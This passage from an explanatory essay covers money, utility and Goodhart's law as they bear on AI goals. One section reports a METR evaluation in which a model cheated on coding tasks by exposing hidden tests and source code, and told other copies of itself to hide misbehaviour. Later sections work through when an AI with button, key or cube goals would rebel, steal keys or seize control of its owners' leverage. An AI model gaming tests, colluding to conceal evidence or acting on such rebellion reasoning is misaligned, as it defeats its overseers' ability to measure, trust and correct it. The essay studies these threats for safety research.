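Lea and Webley collected evidence suggesting that people also notice this difference in less intimate matters. Young adults in Britain didn't think money was a suitable present for their mothers, and people are reluctant to pay neighbours for a favour. A book token is often much more acceptable than the same amount in cash, although it is less useful. People asked to put a price on their children or their loyalty to their country find the question offensive as well as difficult.

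The rules about giving money as a gift vary between cultures. Giving money is a sign of respect in Ghana, and some occasions in Cyprus require it. Whether money spoils a gift may therefore depend on what people take it to mean, just as a banknote's value depends on people accepting it. But money could be a universal measure of value only if everything people value kept its value when priced, and at least some things don't.

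Money is still a good way to compare things people are willing to trade, but it works much less well for things they want to keep. A second-hand shop might offer fifty pence for the blanket that a child refused to put in the copying machine. That may be an accurate estimate of what a stranger would pay, but a helper who relied on it would sell a blanket the child wants to keep.

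## What happens when the valued thing becomes abundant or is manipulated?

Whether an agent gains or loses when something becomes more abundant depends on how its utility function uses the quantity of that thing. The child who wouldn't let anyone copy her blanket has no reason to mind if shops start selling thousands like it, because none of those would be hers. But if everyone else's stock of banknotes grows tenfold, the note in her pocket will buy less, although nobody has touched it.

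### Paperclips, water and medals

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made famous a thought experiment in AI safety about a machine whose only goal is for as many paperclips as possible to exist. The billionth paperclip adds as much to its utility as the first. If paperclips become so common that nobody will pay for one, the machine's utility doesn't fall, because their price isn't part of its goal.

Water has *falling marginal utility*, which means each extra unit is worth less than the one before. Suppose a household would pay up to $500 for its first bucket of the day, $20 for the second, $2 for the third and 10 cents for the fourth. The four buckets are worth $522.10 in total, but the household will pay only 10 cents for the last one, which is why water costs so much less than diamonds. If water becomes more plentiful, the next bucket is worth less, but the household still needs the first one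 to survive.

A medal's value depends partly on how few people have one. We can compare the three cases using simple utility functions:

U_clips = the number that exist

U_water = √(the number the agent has)

U_medal = the number the agent has ÷ the number that exist

| What happens | Paperclips | Water | Medals |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent has the only one | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The agent then gets nine more | 10 | 3.16 | 1 |
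| Other people get nine instead | 10 | 1 | 0.1 |

A medallist who mints nine copies of her medal for herself gains nothing, but if other people get the nine copies, her medal loses 90% of its value. The formula is crude, since copies in her own drawer might also make people doubt the original, but it distinguishes goods like medals from goods like water. We can find out which utility function an agent has by changing how much other people have while keeping the agent's own supply fixed.

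Some things fit more than one column. A diamond in a saw cuts just as well however many diamonds there are, but one in an engagement ring may lose its appeal once it costs no more than glass.

### Printing money in a small town

Money's purchasing power works much like the medal. Suppose a town has 1,000 loaves for sale and 1,000 notes, and its people spend all the notes on all the loaves, so a loaf costs one note. An agent that holds 100 of the notes prints 9,000 more, which nobody can tell from the old ones. There are now 10,000 notes for 1,000 loaves, and the price of a loaf rises to 10 notes.

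The agent's 9,100 notes will buy 910 loaves. Everyone else still has 900 notes between them, but these now buy 90 loaves instead of 900. The agent hasn't baked anything, so the 810 loaves it has gained come from everyone else's share. If the sellers find out and honour only 5% of the agent's claim, it gets 45.5 loaves, less than half of the 100 it could have bought before it started printing.

| Situation | Notes the agent holds | Its share of all notes | Loaves it can buy |
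|---|---|---|---|
| Before printing | 100 | 10% | 100 |
| After printing, if sellers accept its notes | 9,100 | 91% | 910 |
| After sellers cut its claim to 5% | 9,100 | 91% | 45.5 |

An agent that wants notes approves of the printing and doesn't mind what the sellers do afterwards, since it still has 9,100 notes. An agent that wants bread approves of the printing only if the notes are likely enough to work. If q is the probability that sellers honour them in full, and they otherwise honour 5%, it should print when

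910q + 45.5(1 − q) > 100

or q > 0.063. Even a 7% chance of getting away with it is enough. An agent with a goal about the role of the notes, which is to let whoever earns them buy bread, should refuse to print even if it is certain that nobody will ever find out.

The agents also differ in when they stop printing. An agent that prints x notes can buy 1,000 × (100 + x)/(1,000 + x) loaves if sellers accept them all. Printing 90,000 notes instead of 9,000 raises this only from 910 loaves to 990, because the town has 1,000 loaves in total, but it gives the agent that wants notes another 81,000 of them.

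Sellers may also become more suspicious as the number of notes grows, much as the islanders of Yap valued stones less if they were easier to bring home. Suppose that when the agent prints x notes, sellers honour a fraction 1,000/(1,000 + x) of its claim. The agent that wants bread then does best by printing 800 notes, which get it about 278 loaves, while 9,000 would get it only 91. It stops at 800 because of the sellers' suspicion, not because it cares about the currency. If it could force the sellers to take its notes, it would go back to printing.

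### Could a machine safely maximise dollars?

Eliezer Yudkowsky's post *Magical Categories* criticises a proposal that Bill Hibbard made in 2001, years before his work on model-based agents. Hibbard suggested that machines could learn to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and movements, and that we could then make them value that happiness. Yudkowsky objected that such a machine might fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. Hibbard replied that a superintelligent machine would recognise expressions better than any person and wouldn't make such an obvious mistake.

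Yudkowsky answered that labelled photographs of smiles fit more than one category, the same problem as with Demski's bridges. People exclude a molecular smiley face because they know what they wanted the category for. Even a machine with exactly our category of human smiles could wire people's faces into permanent smiles. While the machine was weak, it would seem to work well, because it could produce smiles only by pleasing its programmers.

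In the comments, one reader expected companies to build machines to make money instead, and thought a utility function in dollars "seems fairly unambiguous". Another replied that dollars mean something to people only as tokens in a partly consensual game, so a machine would need a sophisticated understanding of them. A third argued that a machine maximising its dollars could do far better by taking over the Federal Reserve than by running any business, because it could then issue notes of any denomination. If its utility function defined dollars as whatever the Federal Reserve issues, the machine would have a reason to preserve just enough of the institution to satisfy that definition.

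A weak dollar maximiser, like the weak smile maximiser, might behave well for years, because selling people things they want may be its best way to get dollars until it can control the issuer.

The first proposed repair was to measure wealth in goods, such as gold or barrels of oil. The critic replied that the machine could then open an oil bank and issue vouchers for oil it didn't have. Suppose it has 1,000 barrels and issues a million vouchers, each redeemable for a barrel. The other side said that everyone, including the machine, would realise such vouchers were worthless. But the bank can still honour any particular voucher. If the utility function values vouchers one at a time, each is worth a barrel, and the total is a million barrels. The machine may know that the bank would fail if 1,001 people came at once, but its utility function doesn't depend on that.

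If we counted only the oil in the tank as wealth, the machine would have a reason to hoard oil, but people rarely want to be rich for that reason. A basket of many goods would be closer to what people mean by wealth, but somebody has to choose the goods and their weights. For example, a basket that includes an original Van Gogh may become impossible to price, because nobody can make any more of them.

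Dividing the agent's money by a price index has a similar weakness. Suppose we measure the agent's wealth as its notes divided by the official price of a loaf. After printing notes, the agent persuades the town council to fix that price at one note. Its measured wealth is now 9,100 loaves, although the town has only 1,000.

Another repair is to use market value, but a market price applies only to the next small sale. People often value the gold in Fort Knox by multiplying the price of an ounce by the number of ounces, although selling it all would make the price collapse. Suppose gold sells at $2,000 an ounce and the price drops by $1 for every 100 ounces sold. At the starting price, a hoard of 100,000 ounces is worth $200 million. Selling it gradually as the price falls brings in $150 million. Selling it all at once at the final price of $1,000 brings in $100 million.

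To choose among these figures, we have to know what the wealth is for and how soon the owner might need it. We also need a rule about how the machine may influence buyers. A machine that could frighten people into wanting gold would raise the market value of its gold, and we can't use that market value to decide whether the machine should count as richer. Each repair rules out one trick but requires a judgement about what we want wealth for, which measuring wealth in dollars was supposed to make unnecessary.

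The AI researcher Steve Omohundro has argued that an advanced machine would try to protect itself from "counterfeit utility". It probably would, but it would use its own utility function to decide what counts as counterfeit. For example, a machine whose utility comes from notes issued by the Federal Reserve would reject forged notes but accept any number of notes from a Federal Reserve it controlled.

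### Is hyperinflation a kind of wireheading?

During the same debate, one participant called the dollar argument a form of wireheading, which people elsewhere have compared to hyperinflation. In both cases a number rises without an increase in the thing it was supposed to indicate. Before the First World War, a US dollar cost about 4.2 German marks. In November 1923 it cost about 4.2 trillion. Savings of 10,000 marks had fallen in value from nearly $2,400 to about a four-millionth of a cent, and ordinary people carried banknotes denominated in billions of marks.

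Printing marks was closer to taxing people who held or had lent them than to using a delusion box. It brought the German government real goods and labour, as long as sellers accepted the new notes before prices caught up. An agent that uses a delusion box gets no goods or labour from anyone. The printing also helped debtors at their lenders' expense. A farmer who had borrowed 10,000 marks before the war could repay the loan in notes worth almost nothing.

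During the German hyperinflation, workers weren't satisfied by ever larger wages in marks and hurried to spend them before prices rose again. A wireheading agent, by contrast, is content with its signal and needs nobody else to accept it. In November 1923 the government introduced a new currency, the Rentenmark, which replaced the old marks at a rate of one to a trillion. This would have been a catastrophe for somebody who wanted marks for their own sake, but most people were relieved that the new notes kept their value.

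Whether printing money counts as wireheading depends on what the printer wanted. A minister who wants workers to be better off, and prints notes until the wage figures look good, has wireheaded, because the notes raised the figures without making workers better off. A government that wants coal and can still buy it with new notes hasn't wireheaded. Neither has a machine that wants marks for their own sake, since it got what it wanted, though whoever gave it that goal made a mistake.

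### Four ways for a measure to fail

In a 1975 paper on monetary policy, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The better-known version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms that can break the connection between a goal and its measure.

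*Regressional* Goodhart happens because any imperfect measure contains some noise, so choosing high scores also means choosing lucky ones. Suppose the mayor of the town, before anyone prints money, hires the baker with the most notes. If skill and luck contribute equally to the variation in bakers' savings, and both are normally distributed, a baker with 40 notes more than average probably owes only 20 of them to skill. According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), this form seems the easiest to beat, because Bayes' theorem can correct for the noise. The richest baker is still the mayor's best choice after this correction, but she should expect less skill than the notes alone suggest.

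*Extremal* Goodhart happens when selection leads to extreme cases where the old relationship no longer holds. You can estimate the value of ten ounces of gold from the price of one, but not the value of all the gold in Fort Knox. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish cases like this, where the rule was always a simplification, from a change of regime, where a different process takes over, as would happen if the town's sellers decided to stop honouring the agent's notes. Extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate than noise because there may be no sign of it in the ordinary range.

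In *causal* Goodhart, somebody's intervention breaks the connection between the measure M and the goal. A teacher who changes her pupils' marks raises M without teaching them anything, and the Federal Reserve machine does the same with dollars. Manheim and Garrabrant call this metric manipulation. An honest intervention can also spoil a measure. If engineers build hundreds of windmills in a windy valley, the windmills slow the wind, and the earlier measurements no longer apply.

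*Adversarial* Goodhart requires another agent with its own goals. One version is the cobra effect, named after a story, possibly untrue, about British officials in India who paid for dead cobras until people began breeding them. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) gives a similar case from French-colonial Hanoi, where the authorities paid a bounty for rat tails, and rat catchers cut off the tails and released the rats so they could breed. The oil bank is another example, because its owners reward it for claims on oil, expecting it to find oil, and it discovers that printing claims is cheaper.

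*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a response to Garrabrant's earlier list, argues that "adversarial" covers too much and that "regressional" doesn't seem to be what Goodhart's original law was about. The second objection seems right, since the mayor's disappointment with her baker involves no collapse and no attempt at control. Manheim and Garrabrant acknowledge that their categories don't match the original discussions. The adversarial cases also work through the other mechanisms, since the oil bank manipulates a metric just as the teacher does. Knowing whether another agent is involved is still useful, because correcting for noise won't stop someone from breeding rats.

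### When must a proxy fail?

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a result about goals that omit some of what a person cares about. It begins with King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and forgot about food. In the paper's model, a person cares about several features of the world and always prefers more of each, but limited resources eventually force her to give up some of one to get more of another. A robot receives a goal that mentions only some of these features and pursues it as far as it can.

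Their example is a system that recommends content online. The designer cares about advertising revenue (A), the quality of users' engagement (B), the diversity of the content (C) and the well-being of the community (D). Her utility is the sum of the four, and the limit on resources is

A² + B² + C² + D² ≤ 100

C and D are hard to measure, so she tells the robot to maximise A + B. Suppose A and B start at 1 each, C and D start at 7 each, and none can fall below 0.

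| A and B, each | C and D, each | What the robot maximises | What the designer wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

At first the proxy works well, because revenue and engagement start low and are worth improving. After the midpoint, every further gain for the robot harms the designer, and the system ends up worse than it began. Someone who tested it only early on would have concluded that the proxy was good.

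The theorem concerns cases where the loss can be much larger. Write C(s) ≤ 0 for the states s that are physically possible and U(s) for the person's utility. The condition is that, for every number u, the set

{s : C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u}

is compact, which here means closed and bounded. Roughly, if you change the world far enough in any direction, the result is either impossible or bad. When this holds, fully optimising any incomplete proxy brings the person's utility down to u or lower, however low u is, provided that some feature missing from the proxy can fall far enough. In the example nothing could fall below zero, which limited the damage. When the condition doesn't hold, there is some incomplete proxy that the robot can maximise without this happening.

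Falling marginal utility is one thing that can make the condition hold. Suppose a person values paperclips and staples equally, however many she has, and a gram of steel makes one of either. A robot that makes only paperclips leaves her no worse off. But if she wants both gold and food, and each extra ounce of gold is worth less to her while each lost meal matters more, a robot that trades her food for gold will eventually ruin her. Water is cheap because an extra unit is worth little when water is plentiful, but it is dangerous to leave out of a goal because each unit lost matters more as water becomes scarce.

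Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that the robot's goal never changes and that it optimises completely. Real systems have limited power, and their owners can interrupt them. If the robot could leave every feature the proxy omits unchanged, any gain on a suitably chosen proxy would be a real gain, though it is hard to protect features that nobody has listed. The person could also keep updating the proxy to cover whatever she currently cares about most. This guarantees improvement, up to a point, if the robot wastes nothing and doesn't change the world faster than she can respond. If it may waste resources, she can be sure of avoiding a loss only by switching it off immediately.

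A measure that leaves nothing out can still mislead if it contains errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study the simple case

M = G + ξ

where ξ is an error that is independent of the goal G. They find that the outcome depends on how common very large errors are. If the goal and the error both follow a normal distribution, the correlation between M and G among the top scorers shrinks towards zero, but extremely slowly. If huge errors are common enough compared with huge values of G, the correlation among the top scorers becomes negative. A fairly high score usually takes both real quality and a favourable error, while an astronomical score is almost certainly the result of an astronomical error and says little about quality. So beyond a certain point, a higher score is a worse sign.

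El-Mhamdi and Hoang use *weak* Goodhart for cases where further optimisation of the measure is useless and *strong* Goodhart for cases where it is harmful. They warn that when large errors are common, even a correlation of 0.99 between the measure and the goal may not justify selecting fewer than the top 14% of candidates. Choosing the top 1% safely would require a correlation of about 0.99995.

The assumption of independence fits the mayor and her bakers better than the town's money printer, who adds the error on purpose. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that without independence, if very large errors are most common where G is very bad, optimising M can lower the expected value of G without limit, even though the errors average zero at every value of G. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) develops a version of the theory without assuming independence.

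### Eleven hours or 270

METR measures AI systems by their *50% time horizon*, which is how long a person takes to do tasks that the system completes half the time. It doesn't measure how long the system can keep running (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026). The test uses over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day (Transformer, *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*).

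METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and found that it cheated at a higher rate than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. METR counts a model as cheating when it raises its score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In one task the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it would have to pass. In another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

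| How METR treats the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

Transformer notes that the model is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an older Anthropic model, under the usual rule. If the cheating counts as success, its horizon is at least 24 times longer. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

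Counting the cheating as success is like accepting the town's printed notes at face value. Counting it as failure gives the model no credit for cheating, but doesn't show whether it could have solved the task honestly. Leaving the attempts out seems fairer, but it left METR with no data from several of the most informative long tasks, because the model had cheated on them.

This is metric manipulation, and it doesn't require the model to want a high score for its own sake. METR believes the rate of cheating can also depend on the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks, so the same model might have produced a smaller gap between the estimates if the testers had written the instructions differently.

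METR had to rely instead on other benchmark results and the long-term trend, and concluded from them that the model's abilities in software and research were not far beyond those of the best existing systems. OpenAI had supplied those benchmark results, and its legal and communications staff had to approve METR's post. METR reports that it changed none of its conclusions because of that review.

The cheating was at least easy to see. METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had detected and shared similar incidents from its own use of the model, since this suggested the company would also notice something worse. If later models misbehave much less, METR may become more worried, because those models may have learned to avoid detection. Some of the incidents OpenAI reported already involved the model telling another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. METR thinks it would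 take deep access to the company's internal systems to tell whether a model has improved or has only become better at hiding, and outside evaluators don't get that access in an ordinary pre-release test.

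## Can an AI be given a goal about a harmless object or an unforgeable token?

To avoid the trouble with printed notes and inflated test scores, a designer could give an AI a goal about something nobody else needs, such as a worthless button, or about a token nobody can print. If the goal took few resources to satisfy, and the AI's owners decided whether to satisfy it, the AI would have a reason to cooperate even if they had failed to teach it to care about people.

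### A button that does nothing

Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, imagines an AI whose final goal is that nobody ever presses a particular red button in a command bunker. The button isn't connected to anything and could be made of Play-Doh, so pressing it would cause nothing. The AI cares about the pressing itself, whether or not it could ever find out. Its goal is therefore about the object, and having the button is irrelevant, because an AI that owned the button would still fail if somebody pressed it.

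The owners can use the goal only if the AI believes that the button is more likely to stay unpressed if it serves them than if it rebels. This requires them to be willing to press the button after a failed rebellion. Suppose there is a 1% chance that somebody presses the button while the AI cooperates. A rebellion succeeds with probability p, and nobody ever presses the button after a successful one. If the owners always press it after a failed rebellion, the button stays unpressed with probability p if the AI rebels and 0.99 if it cooperates, so the AI should rebel only if p is above 0.99. But if the owners would only switch the AI off after a failed rebellion, the button would still have a 99% chance of staying unpressed. Rebelling would then keep it unpressed with probability p + 0.99(1 − p), which is more than 0.99 for any p above zero.

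The owners can also carry out their threat only once. After somebody presses the button, the AI has permanently failed at its goal, so the owners can't use the button to make things worse for it.

### Keys as wages

Bostrom's second design gives the AI *cryptographic reward tokens*, an idea he credits to Carl Shulman. Each token is a sequence of numbers that serves as the key to a cipher. The designers generate the ciphers before creating the AI, then build them into its motivation system. The owners store the keys somewhere secure, hand them over at a steady rate while the AI cooperates, and quickly destroy them if it tries to seize them.

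Each cipher is like a lock. Anyone can try a key, but a good lock gives no hint about how to find the right one. A key of 256 binary digits has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, and a computer that tried a billion billion of them every second would need about 4 × 10⁵¹ years to try them all. A key can't be forged the way a banknote can, because any number that opens the lock is the key. The AI wants to have the keys, not spend them, so it doesn't need anyone else to accept them. Nobody can cause inflation by issuing more, since the designers fixed the set of ciphers in advance.

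This is a goal of possession, but to know a key is already to have it. The AI can get one without taking it away from anybody, and its owners can't take it back without altering the AI's memory. (The AI could also make itself believe that it had a key, but it has no reason to do so if it wants the keys and not the belief.)

### A margin of one part in ten thousand

Bostrom combines the tokens with a *bounded* utility function, one that can't rise above a fixed maximum. The first token gives the AI 99% of that maximum, the second gives it 99% of what remains, and so on. If the maximum is 1, its utility after n tokens is

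U = 1 − 0.01ⁿ

which is already 0.999999 after three. An AI that valued every token equally might take a large risk for a chance to seize a million of them. With Bostrom's function, the next token is worth 99 times as much as all the later ones put together.

Bostrom claims that the AI would always cooperate if it believed that cooperating carried a risk below 1% of losing the next token, and rebelling a risk of at least 2%. We can check this by writing R for the utility the AI has yet to gain. Cooperation gives it at least a 99% chance of a token worth 0.99R. Rebellion gives it at most a 98% chance of everything that remains, and nothing otherwise, if failure ends the payments:

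Cooperation ≥ 0.99 × 0.99R = 0.9801R

Rebellion ≤ 0.98 × R = 0.98R

He is right, but only by 0.0001R. If the risk of cooperating were 1.02% instead of 1%, the next token would no longer guarantee cooperation.

The margin is wider if we count the later tokens. Suppose each arrives with probability 0.99 and the payments end the first time one doesn't. If V is the value of cooperating, then V = 0.99 × (0.99R + 0.01V), so V is about 0.9899R.

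Suppose the punishment is more lenient, so that a failed rebel loses the next token but can still get the later ones, which are worth 0.01R in total. Rebellion could then be worth up to 0.98R + 0.02 × 0.01R = 0.9802R.

| If an attempt fails, the AI loses | Cooperation, counting only the next token | Cooperation, counting later tokens too | Rebellion, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the remaining tokens | 0.9801R | 0.9899R | 0.98R |
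| Only the next token | 0.9801R | 0.99R | 0.9802R |

With the lenient punishment, the next token alone doesn't guarantee cooperation, so the AI must also expect later payments. The owners would have even less control if the AI cared only about how many tokens it had. The token after the lost one would then be worth 0.99R, so an AI that rebelled, failed and went back to work would lose little except time, and rebellion could be worth almost R.

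### A cube on a desk for 4.33 years

A suggestion from 2026 returns to an ordinary object. In an online discussion about giving AIs preferences that are cheap to satisfy, somebody proposed making an AI care how long a tungsten cube stays on the desk of a certain AI executive. The utility function is

U = ∫₀^∞ e^(−0.231t) × C(t) dt

where t is the time in years and C(t) is 1 whenever there is a tungsten cube on the desk and 0 whenever there isn't. The exponential term makes each year worth about 21% less than the year before. If the cube never leaves the desk, C(t) is always 1 and

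U = ∫₀^∞ e^(−0.231t) dt = 1/0.231 ≈ 4.33

which is the maximum. The first T years provide a fraction 1 − e^(−0.231T) of it. The proposer chose a rate of (ln 2)/3, or about 0.231, so that half the utility would come from the first three years, when the company would be using the AI, and half from the rest of history. Ten years provide 90%. After a century, less than a billionth remains.

The proposer saw two advantages over an AI that wants reward. First, the developers can leave the cube on the desk without affecting how they train or use the AI, whereas they also use rewards to train it. Second, it is fairly clear how much cube time a possible future contains. The function doesn't require the same cube throughout, so a secret swap wouldn't matter, but somebody would have to decide whether a new desk counts if the executive buys one.

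Owners can punish an AI more precisely with a cube than with a button, because they can put the cube back. Removing it for a week at the start reduces the AI's utility by about 0.4% of the maximum. Owners can also make rebellion less attractive by looking after the cube. Suppose the cube has a 1% chance per year of disappearing permanently. The AI's expected utility is then 1/(0.231 + 0.01), or 4.15. If a successful rebellion would make the cube perfectly safe, raising the AI's utility to 4.33, and the owners would permanently remove the cube after a failed one, the AI should rebel only if its chance of success is above 4.15/4.33, or about 0.96. If a better lock on the office door reduces the yearly risk to 0.1%, that threshold rises to about 0.996.

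### Burying the button and stealing the keys

The same goals give an AI a reason to take the button, keys or cube out of its owners' control.

| | Button | Keys | Cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the AI wants | Nobody ever presses it | To know them | One stays on the desk |
| What the owners can threaten | To press it, once | To destroy the remaining keys | To remove it for as long as they like |
| How the AI could end the threat | Destroy or bury it | Break the ciphers or steal the keys | Take over the office |

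An AI with the goal of keeping a Play-Doh button from being pressed could achieve it by melting the button, since nobody can press a button that no longer exists. If the designers counted destruction as a press, the AI could encase the button in concrete. In either case it would have no further reason to serve its owners. It might need to hire only one workman to do this, so it could act long before it was able to overpower anyone. If its goal also covered replacement buttons, it would have to prevent anybody from making one, which is much more ambitious.

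The AI may be able to recover the keys without breaking the cipher mathematically. Bostrom warns that traces of the random numbers might survive in an observer's brain or in the microstructure of the device that generated them. If a program generated the keys from a shorter number, called a seed, the AI could search for the seed. A seed of 40 binary digits has about a trillion possible values, and our imaginary computer could try them all in about a millionth of a second. Bostrom adds that a superintelligence might build large quantum computers or discover new physics that made other kinds of computer possible.

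The AI could also steal the keys, or persuade the person guarding them to hand them over. The owners have to notice the attempt and destroy the keys before the AI can read them. Because a key is only information, an outsider who copied the keys could reward the AI just as its owners could, while the originals stayed in the safe.

A perfect cipher lets the AI check that a token is genuine, but not that its owners will deliver one. Bostrom points out that the AI might reasonably worry that the operator will change his mind, demand more work, fail to notice that it has done its part, or become incapacitated. If the AI puts the chance of delivery at 0.9 instead of 0.99, the expected value of working for the next token is only 0.9 × 0.99R = 0.891R. A rebellion with a 90% chance of success could then be the better choice.

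The owners also need to know whether the AI has done what they wanted. If they hand out keys for work that looks good, an AI that wants keys has a reason to make bad work look good whenever that is easier than doing good work.

### Never quite certain

Bostrom calls a goal *resource-satiable* if an agent could satisfy it with a small amount of resources. All three goals seem to qualify. Leaving a button alone, for example, takes few resources. But an agent that has satisfied such a goal can still keep working to make sure of it.

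Bostrom's example is a machine that must make exactly one million paperclips. It gains nothing from an extra paperclip, but it still has a reason to keep working after it has made a million. Its expected utility is its probability of success, which a sensible agent never puts at exactly 1. It can count the paperclips again, inspect each one for defects, or build more computers to consider whether it hallucinated making them. As long as each check raises the probability slightly and uses up nothing the machine values, it should carry on. Accepting any number between 999,000 and 1,001,000 doesn't help, because the machine can't be completely certain that it has met that goal either.

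The designers could instead let the machine choose the first plan it thinks of that has at least a 95% chance of success. Bostrom replies that this plan might be the one that maximises the probability of success, with all the computers that involves. A commenter in *Superintelligence 13*, an online reading-group discussion of his chapter, proposed that an AI should halt and wait for instructions once it is 99.95% sure that it has made a small improvement. This would stop the endless recounting of paperclips, but it doesn't restrict how the machine reaches 99.95%. The rule is also hard to apply to the button, because the AI would have to be 99.95% sure that nobody will ever press it.

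The cube's discount rate makes the problem smaller. Suppose the yearly risk to the cube starts at 1% and each guard the AI hires halves it. The first guard adds 0.088 to the AI's expected utility, the second 0.045, the third 0.023, the fourth 0.012 and the fifth 0.006. All the guards after the fourth can add only about 0.012 in total. If hiring each guard lowers the AI's utility by 0.01, it will hire four and stop. If hiring guards doesn't lower its utility, it will hire as many as it can get, because each one still helps a little.

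So discounting isn't enough unless the AI is also penalized for using resources, and the penalty has to cover everything it might use up. If the penalty covered wages but not land, the AI could replace the guards with a very wide moat. The AI that recommended content and ignored its users' well-being went wrong in the same way. Bostrom allows that a penalty for wide-ranging effects on the world might prevent such behaviour, but warns that it is easier to convince yourself you have a solution than to find one.

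### Does one insatiable preference spoil the rest?

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give a more general argument against relying on modest goals in *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It. A diver who runs out of oxygen will fight to reach the surface, but she doesn't stockpile air once she has enough. If she also wants to make the world better, she can always use more resources, because that wish is insatiable. They expect an AI to have many preferences, and only one of them has to be insatiable for the AI to want all the remaining resources.

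They think a preference can also be insatiable because the AI is never certain it has succeeded, or because it wants to protect something until the end of time. A superintelligence that cared only about painting one car red could keep checking the colour and building defences against anyone who might paint it blue. The argument seems to apply fully to the button, since a press in a million years would be as bad as one tomorrow. It applies much less to the cube, because the discount rate makes anything a million years away almost worthless.

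The tokens show how quickly a minor preference can take over. Suppose an AI's utility is

U = T + 0.000001 × G

where T is its utility from tokens and G is the fraction of the galaxy that it has turned into paperclips. Both have a maximum of 1, so tokens matter a million times as much to it as paperclips. After four tokens, it has only 0.00000001 of T left to gain. A rebellion with a 50% chance of winning the whole galaxy is worth 0.0000005 in paperclips, which is 50 times as much. The AI should therefore rebel, and since it already knows the first four keys, its owners can't threaten to take them back.

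A cube gives the owners a hold over the AI for much longer. If we rescale its utility so that the maximum is 1 and add the same minor wish for paperclips, the AI still has half its cube utility to lose after three years. It would take about 60 years for a 50% chance of the galaxy to be worth the risk of losing the cube. Oxygen is similar, because a diver with a full tank today still needs air tomorrow. So owners who want an AI to keep cooperating do better to provide something it continues to need than to give it something it keeps.

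The calculation also shows that an AI can always want more without being willing to gamble for it. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, makes this the basis of its proposal. It recommends training AIs to have approximately the utility function

u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w)

where w is the AI's wealth in dollars. This function never stops rising, so the AI is strictly insatiable. But it can't rise above 1, and most of the rise comes early. Suppose a rebellion has a 50% chance of winning the universe and otherwise leaves the AI with nothing, while its owners offer it a payment that it has a 51% chance of receiving. The AI should cooperate if 0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01w)) is more than 0.5, which is true of any payment of at least $394.

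This answers Yudkowsky and Soares only if all of the AI's preferences are bounded. If the AI above also cared about the number of paperclips, with no upper limit, even a tiny weight on each one could make the galaxy worth more to it than any supply of tokens. *Risk-Averse AIs* uses a similar point to explain why developers shouldn't just pay AIs in worthless "points". An AI that cared about both points and paperclips could rebel for the paperclips. Money is different because it can buy paperclips or almost anything else. The paper conjectures that if training makes an AI cautious about money, the AI will have to become cautious about whatever it would buy with it. If so, this is an argument against all three harmless goals, because an AI could be devoted to its cube and still be reckless about everything else.

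*The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, considers an AI for which 90% of its motivation is easy to satisfy and the other 10% is a wish for power. Redwood worries that once the AI's owners satisfy the 90%, it will be free to pursue power, though the satisfied part will still make it afraid of getting caught. If the AI would lose everything in a failed rebellion, it should rebel only when its chance of success is above 0.9. But if it could sabotage some research with no risk of detection, the satisfied 90% would give it no reason either way, so its choice would depend only on its wish for power.

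Neither proposal is meant to restrain an AI whose rebellion is sure to succeed. *Risk-Averse AIs* says its bargain works only while the AI thinks payment is more likely than a successful rebellion, and Redwood Research says that meeting an AI's easily satisfied preferences won't keep working indefinitely as AIs become more capable. Yudkowsky and Soares are mainly worried about superintelligent AIs, so much of the disagreement is about how useful it would be to restrain weaker ones. They add that an AI with modest needs might still see people as a threat. This seems especially likely with the button and the cube, because the owners' power over the AI comes from being the people most likely to press the button or remove the cube.

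Bostrom mentions that the possibility of living in a computer simulation might restrain even an AI that was certain it could win. Suppose the AI gives this possibility a probability of 0.5, thinks the simulation's makers would give tokens only to AIs that cooperate, and needs one token to be nearly satisfied. Rebelling gives it about a 0.5 chance of getting a token. Cooperating gives it a 0.95 chance, if its owners and the simulators would each provide one with probability 0.95. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible would act as if it weren't in a simulation, because it could make vastly more of them in the real world. The argument works only if the AI's goal is satiable and it believes the simulators favor cooperation. If it thought they were just as likely to reward escape, the argument would give it no reason to cooperate.

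### Could training produce such a goal?

In Bostrom's proposal, the designers build the ciphers into the AI's motivation system. With a neural network, they would have to instill the goal by training, and the network might learn a different one.

Suppose trainers reward a network whenever it receives a valid key, and a separate program checks the key. The network may learn the goal of receiving the message "key accepted", just as the CoinRun agent learned to go right. Anyone who could forge the message could then satisfy that goal without a key, however strong the cipher was. Training the network to check each key itself would make this less likely, though it might still learn the goal of passing the check.

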